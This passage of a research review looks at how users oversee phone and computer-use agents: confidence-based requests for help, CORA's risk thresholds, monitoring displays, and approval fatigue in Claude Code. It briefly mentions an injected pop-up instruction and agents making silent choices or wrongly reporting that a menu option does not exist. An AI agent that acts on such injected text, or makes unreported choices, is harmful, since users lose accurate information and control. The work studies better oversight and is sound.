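One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. The agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. A sighted user might see the alternatives on the page and change the order, so asking too little is a bigger problem when the user is blind and never hears about them.

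Morae also works in a web browser. At each step, its model writes questions about the request, such as which flavour the user wants, and tries to answer them from the user's words, the page and the earlier actions. If it can't answer an important one, the agent pauses and creates a form that works with a screen reader and describes how the options differ. The run continues once the user chooses. Because the model checks these sources first, the agent doesn't have to ask about details the user has already given.

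In a test on 256 tasks with eight types of interface, this method detected necessary pauses better than a direct prompt or OpenAI's web agent Operator did. Ten blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and an agent that never paused. With Morae, they completed more tasks, chose options closer to their preferences and felt more in control.

Participants also made more varied choices with Morae. This supports the idea that their tastes differed in ways the other agents' choices didn't reflect, since an agent that always picks the first suitable product gives everyone the same one. The study was small and used websites, but product lists in phone apps create the same problem.

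### Asking when confidence is low

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure of its next action. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to rate its confidence in each action. The agent receives the request, a screenshot and the previous actions, and outputs the next action with a score from 1 to 5. If the score is below a threshold, it requests help. The helper then supplies the next action directly, for example by tapping a filter button the agent missed.

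To produce the training scores, the researchers let an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, attempt tasks on real phones while GPT-4o judged each action. A score of 5 meant the action was correct. The trained agent therefore learned where OS-Atlas-Pro-7B tends to fail.

In *Mobile-Aptus*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that OS-Kairos asked too often because it sometimes gave correct actions a low score. They looked for training steps where the score was on the wrong side of the threshold and collected the steps most similar to each one. They then trained the model on pairs of scores, one right and one wrong, to prefer the right one.

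| Measure | OS-Atlas-Pro-7B alone | OS-Kairos | Mobile-Aptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tasks completed | 14.3% | 88.2% | 68.3% |
| Interventions per recorded task | 0 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Share of these interventions that were necessary | – | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Tasks completed on real phones, out of 50 | 13 | 35 | 31 |
| Interventions per task on real phones | 0 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

On the recorded tasks, the correction reduced unnecessary interventions from about 0.47 to 0.16 per task. It also reduced necessary ones from about 1.12 to 0.90, which helps explain why fewer tasks succeeded.

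On real phones, Mobile-Aptus saved 0.32 interventions per task, but its completion rate was 8 percentage points lower, which is one extra failure for every four interventions saved. If each intervention takes 15 seconds, this trade is worthwhile only if the user loses less than a minute to each failed task. The difference between 35 and 31 completed tasks could easily be due to chance. On the recorded tasks, the gap is clearer and the trade is worse, with one extra failure for fewer than three interventions saved.

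Confidence scores are also less useful in unfamiliar apps. When Wu and colleagues trained both agents on one dataset and tested them on another, OS-Kairos requested 6.4 interventions per task and Mobile-Aptus 5.2. Tasks in the second dataset average about seven steps, so the user would have had to help with most of them.

### Limiting the share of harmful actions

A confidence score estimates how likely an action is to be right, but not how much harm a mistake would do. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate model that scores the risk of each action before a phone agent carries it out. The model takes the original request, the screen, the previous actions and the proposed action, and gives a score from 0 to 1. The agent goes ahead if the score is at or below a threshold τ.

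To set τ, the researchers use conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from labelled examples. The user picks a budget α, the largest acceptable share of steps at which the agent carries out a harmful action. Given n examples, let H(τ) be the number of harmful ones that would get past the threshold. The method takes the highest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,075 examples and a budget of 5%, at most 52 harmful actions may go undetected. If the user's steps resemble the examples, the expected share of steps with an undetected harmful action stays within the budget.

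In CORA, when an action's score is above the threshold, another model determines whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop the run. In one example, the agent was about to tap a button that would buy an app immediately, and CORA asked the user to confirm. CORA also keeps the user's original request fixed, so a pop-up with a password prompt can't become a new instruction.

Feng and colleagues compared several thresholds on 1,075 steps. The reported percentages imply these counts:

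| Threshold | Harmful actions carried out | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 118 |
| 0.952, chosen for a 5% budget | 26 | 108 |

The chosen threshold stays well within the budget and blocks the fewest actions. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, it avoids 45 blocks but lets through 20 more harmful actions. By the rule for asking, that is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than about two and a quarter times as bad as an interruption. A wrong payment or a leaked photo is far worse than that. The method finds the most permissive threshold the budget allows, which isn't necessarily the one that minimizes the combined harm from interruptions and harmful actions.

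Because the budget applies to steps rather than whole runs, a 5% budget allows an average of one harmful action in every two ten-step runs. If fewer than about 5% of the examples are harmful, the method can meet the budget by letting every action through. Harmful actions also all count equally, whether the agent shares a location or empties a bank account. A cautious user would need a much smaller budget and perhaps a separate one for payments.

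The researchers also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. CORA blocked 19% of steps in the harmful tasks but only 0.4% in the harmless ones. It would therefore seldom interrupt ordinary use with a question, especially since not every block led to one. CORA made the agent modestly safer. In the harmful tasks, 5.3% of the actions the agent carried out were harmful, compared with 6.4% when the same agent, AutoGLM, ran without CORA.

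CORA's "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.8% on the harmful tasks is the share of steps that went ahead, not the share of tasks completed. The evidence on task success comes from 20 ordinary AndroidWorld tasks. AutoGLM completed eight of them with CORA and six without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Test users who are always right

Many of these tests replace the user with prepared answers. Annotators wrote the VeriOS answers in advance, and in the recorded tests of OS-Kairos and Mobile-Aptus, the helper always supplies the correct action. As Wu and colleagues point out in the Mobile-Aptus paper, an agent that asked for help at every step would complete every task in such a test. Judging agents by success rate alone therefore favors those that ask too often.

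Other tests use a language model to simulate the user, and the model can respond to questions nobody anticipated. MobileWorld includes such tasks, and Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in a similar way. A simulated user that always answers correctly and immediately still leaves out much of the burden that questions place on real users.

The answers an agent gets in real use can be wrong. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the person helping OS-Kairos on real phones with GPT-4o, the agent completed 16 of the 50 tasks instead of 35, barely more than the 13 that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed alone. Mobile-Aptus also did worse with several GPT-4o agents as helpers, completing 47% of the recorded tasks instead of 68%. These results show that a well-timed request for help achieves little if the help is poor, although people make different mistakes from GPT-4o, so how much human errors would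 matter is still unknown.

Real users may also answer late. If the user doesn't see a question for an hour, the app may log them out or release a seat it was holding. When they return, they have to remember what the task was. All of this adds to c, the burden of the question, which is effectively zero with a simulated user.

A simulated user also usually has fixed preferences. Real people may not know what they want until they see the options. Some CowPilot users, for example, realized they had left something out only when they saw the agent's choice. A user who answers "lemon" might change their mind if they learned that the lime water has much better ratings. A prepared answer can't show whether the agent gave the user enough information to choose.

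Tests could account for these problems by including wrong and late answers at the rates measured in real users, and by taking points off for each question. At the 15 seconds per intervention assumed above, an agent that asked at every step of a ten-step task would add two and a half minutes, which may be longer than the user needs to do the task by hand.

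## Trust and attention over long or repeated use

A question from the agent helps only if the user notices it. In most studies of correction, participants sat in front of the agent, knew the task and had nothing else to do. At home, someone might ask the agent to find Saturday's train and send Bob the time, and then start cooking. When they come back, the run may have finished or stopped 20 minutes ago, and they have to work out what happened. If the last ten runs went well, they may not check the result.

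For *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on desktop agents how they worked. Twelve said they turned to other tasks while the AI was busy. The tools gave few signs of progress, so some people kept switching back to check. Those who returned after a long wait often had to scroll through logs or chat messages to find out how far the AI had got.

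### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent really is at a particular kind of task. High trust is just a high level of trust, whether or not the agent deserves it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of train searches and 80% of messages, and two users have these expectations:

| Task | Agent's success rate | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a train | 98% | 89% | 98% |
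| Sending a message | 80% | 89% | 80% |

Ana and Ben would report the same overall trust in the agent on a questionnaire. But if each makes ten requests of each kind and has time to check ten results, Ben checks all ten messages, which contain two failures on average. Ana has no reason to prefer either kind, so she checks five of each and finds about one failure.

A series of successful runs is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. If the user overlooks half of the failures, as participants in the Microsoft research did, the chance that ten runs in a row look successful rises to 60%. A user who stops checking the agent's work stops learning how reliable it is until it makes an obvious mistake. Even so, checking less makes sense when failures are rare and little is at stake.

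Researchers measure trust in different ways, and the results can disagree. They may ask people what they want, such as a particular design or a chance to confirm purchases (stated preference), or have them score their trust on a questionnaire (rated trust). They may also record how often people look at the agent and which errors they fix (observed checking). To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers also have to know when the agent was wrong. Confidence alone can mislead, since people in the final Microsoft study felt surer about the errors they missed when they had the new interface.

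### AgentLens: a phone agent in the background

Users can easily watch an agent that operates the visible screen, but they can't do anything else on the phone while it works. An agent that works in the background leaves the phone free but shows the user very little. *AgentLens* (Kim, Joung and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that combines the two approaches. It works on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, and uses the real screen when it needs to communicate with the user.

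In early studies, people liked this combination, but the best kind of view depended on the task. AgentLens therefore chooses between the full app screen, part of it, and an interface that the agent generates for the occasion. If the agent can't tell which Bob the user means, for example, it could show only the two matching contacts. A user who wanted to look through earlier messages before choosing would need the full screen.

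The researchers then ran a controlled study with 21 participants, 18 of whom (86%) preferred AgentLens. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 65% to 95%. AgentLens also had the best usability of the designs compared, scoring 1.94 on the Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. Participants rated their intention to use it at 6.43 out of 7.

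These results are good evidence of what people prefer, but they don't show whether participants caught more mistakes. A view that opens when the agent needs user input can't expose an error the agent hasn't detected. For example, if the agent wrongly selects the "Bob's birthday" chat and detects no ambiguity, the view won't open.

### Sidekick: doing sums while an agent fills in a spreadsheet

Chang and colleagues measured checking more directly, though on a desktop computer. Their system, Sidekick, keeps a small display on top of the user's other work, with a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a screenshot and a colour. After each action, a model compares the screen with the intended result to judge whether the action succeeded. The colour changes from green to yellow after four failed actions in a row, to orange after seven and to red after nine, when Sidekick also pauses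 the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick replays the completed actions with a spoken summary while the agent waits.

The researchers tested it with 30 people, whose average age was 23. Participants solved two-digit sums while the agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had told the agent to make two mistakes in each column. Each participant did two eight-minute sessions under each of four conditions:

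| Average per session | No agent | Chat window | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | – | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Monitoring time per switch | – | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Workload, 0–100 | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with the chat window, and did not spend measurably more time monitoring the agent. They rated their workload lower with an agent than without one, but the ratings showed no difference between the three displays. Sidekick's total score was clearly higher than the text display's, but its lead over the chat window could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

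The reported scores imply about 64 points on the main task, arithmetic, with Sidekick and 69 or 70 with the other two displays. Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick did not disrupt the task, since the difference was not significant, but a small disruption is possible. One participant preferred the plain chat window because Sidekick had "too many things going on".

The text display scored lower overall than the plain chat window, although that difference could also be due to chance. The text display summarized the agent's progress but never changed colour, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". A display that never looks alarming can make people think they don't need to keep checking.

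The experiment doesn't show which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two wrong entries in a column would not normally turn the display yellow. The colours probably helped more when the agent was stuck, while the replay and screenshots helped people find wrong entries.

Participants' trust ratings were similar for all three displays, which may be reasonable because the agent was the same each time. But the ratings did not reflect the difference in errors.

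Participants also had an unusually strong reason to check. A correct entry earned three points, a wrong one lost 12 and each sum earned one, so correcting a single entry was worth as much as 15 sums. In pilot tests, people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when it was larger. At home, users aren't scored, and they may not know how serious a mistake would be until it happens.

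### Calm Agent: a proposal for returning users

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal without a user test. It starts from the observation that a task may run for hours while the user pays attention to it for only a few seconds at a time. Jin and colleagues want users to be able to do three things whenever they return:

- Delegate: set or change the goal in ordinary language.
- Adjust: use a ready-made control, such as a pause button.
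- Check: see the current state without giving an instruction.

The software keeps a record of each task's goal, limits, current state, available controls and history, which remains available when the user closes the window. Orvlet, a desktop research prototype, runs tasks in a background browser and shows each one as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds without use. If the agent needs information, its question stays at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it.

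Controls also keep their meaning between visits. Someone who asks for jazz instead of the current music still finds the same pause button in the same place. This should help people who return without remembering what they were doing. A phone has little room for anything larger than a button label.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that several tasks may need attention at once. An agent that grouped its questions would interrupt the user less often but could delay an urgent one. An agent that learns from the user's habits could also draw the wrong conclusion, because someone who ignores a notification may still want to receive them. The examples in the paper include music, clocks and share prices, where a mistake does little harm. A display that suits these tasks may be too easy to miss when an agent is about to spend money.

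### What people told Apple they wanted

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 20 Apple employees to learn what people want from an agent. All 20 already knew something about such agents. They typed requests and watched what they thought was an agent working in a web browser. A researcher in another room was operating the browser, which participants learned only at the end.

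Each participant did six tasks, either booking a holiday home or shopping online. Some went wrong on purpose. The supposed agent selected the wrong dates, for example, or got stuck looking for a colour that didn't exist. Others involved a payment or a conversation with customer service. Participants commented as they went along, and their wishes depended on the situation:

| Situation | What participants tended to want |
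|---|---|
| A familiar site and little risk | Leave the agent to work and read a short summary at the end |
| An unfamiliar site, even with little risk | See the steps, with explanations and pauses for confirmation |
| A purchase they couldn't cancel, or contact with another person | Confirm just before the agent acts |
| A long or complicated task | Look over a short plan first |
| An open-ended search | See the options and choose between them |

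One participant described registering a bus card for the first time. Little was at stake, but they wanted to go step by step because they didn't know the system. Another expected people to let an agent buy pizza once it had worked a few times, but to hesitate over larger purchases.

People therefore wanted the most control in the places they knew least, where they may also be worst at spotting mistakes. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed the fewest hidden defects.

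Participants disagreed about whether the agent should make assumptions without telling them. In a task to find a place to stay in Springfield, a name shared by many towns, one participant thought the agent should work out the right town from context, as a personal assistant would. Another, who was shopping, did not want the agent to pick a product without mentioning another with a similar name. A third accepted an unmentioned choice between nearly equivalent alternatives but objected when they were completely different products. Participants also wanted to know when the agent departed from a plan they had approved.

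Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said that errors undermined their trust, particularly when the agent made something up. The study collected comments but no trust ratings before and after an assumption, so it doesn't show how much trust users lose when an agent makes an assumption without telling them, or how long that loss lasts. The results suggest that an agent can make small assumptions without asking if it reports them, but should ask before making one that changes the outcome.

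Participants also predicted that they wouldn't watch the agent closely in everyday use, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. One pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough for someone who isn't looking at the screen. These are stated preferences from technology workers in a single session, and they could check quite different things after months of use.

### When taking over is difficult

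All these designs assume that the user can take over if necessary. For a blind person, this can mean moving through an unfamiliar screen one element at a time with a screen reader. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The researchers built an interface that let participants give commands, follow the agent's progress and review its actions with a screen reader.

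The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. It completed 661 (52.5%), partly completed 431 and failed at 166. In the partly completed tasks, it got through an average of 68% of the necessary steps before it went wrong, and the user then had to find out which steps were missing.

Some of these failures were easier to notice by sight than with a screen reader. When asked to save a Word document as a PDF, the agent chose the right format but never pressed the final Save button. A sighted user would notice that the dialog box was still open. In another case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for the margins the user wanted. A user who can't glance at the menus has to trust that report or search them with a screen reader.

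The interviews also showed that trust affected what people delegated. Some participants never gave the agent banking tasks, passwords or personal documents. Others stopped delegating a type of task after repeated failures. For example, when the agent failed at advanced formatting in Word, they avoided similar work in OneNote. Nobody ran the avoided tasks, so it is unknown whether participants showed good judgement or too little trust. The 52.5% success rate therefore applies only to tasks that people were willing to delegate.

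Participants often wanted help with a step rather than having either side take over completely. One wanted to hear "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next". They also wanted the agent to ask before important clicks, in line with the results for Morae, which pauses when a blind user has a choice to make. For these users, a good handover has to describe the current screen, what the agent has changed and what remains to be done, as well as return control.

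People who ask an agent for help because they can't do a task by hand may be unable to take over from it. This can include older adults who find it hard to book transport or pay on a phone. *ElderBench* (2026) contains 249 phone tasks in 20 Android apps, collected in interviews with older adults. It tests how well agents follow requests in older adults' own words and covers what goes wrong when the agents fail. It doesn't show whether older adults would notice a mistake or be able to correct it.

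Studies in which people correct agents provide little evidence about older beginners because their participants are mostly young, as in the MobileGPT and CowPilot studies. They may greatly underestimate how much effort an older beginner needs to take over from an agent.

### How checking changes with experience

The best field data on repeated use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Blockchain News gives these figures from a study that Anthropic published in 2026:

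| Behaviour | New users | Users with about 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may act without approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, but this doesn't prove that they caught more errors. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they switch on automatic approval, they have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could become more frequent even if users were no more attentive.

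Growing trust is also not the only possible explanation for the change. According to The Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code required approval for each action by default. Some people may just have adjusted the settings to their taste. People who were unhappy with the agent had probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Approval can become a habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of actions if only 3% deserved refusal. Researchers would have to count how many harmful actions users approved to distinguish careless approval from careful review.

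Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer approvals the default on several plans. The company reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, many of the approvals added work without making the agent safer.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi also looked for ways to check less, aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But they also did some of the oversight in advance by configuring the agent before giving it a task. Phone users could do something similar by blocking the agent from certain apps, a limit that works even when nobody is watching. One of Apple's participants wanted to keep an agent out of the health app altogether.

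The figures for Claude Code don't transfer directly to phones. Most of its users write software, and they can often test code and restore an earlier version. A phone user can't test a message before sending it to Bob, and may not be able to take it back. Users also gain experience more slowly on a phone. At one request a day, 750 sessions would take more than two years.

The habit of approving prompts without reading them is more likely to carry over to phone agents than the skill of interrupting at the right moments. The habit comes from seeing many similar prompts that are nearly always harmless. An experienced programmer may recognize a strange command, but someone who leaves a phone agent in the background sees few of its actions and gets less practice at telling a good run from a bad one.
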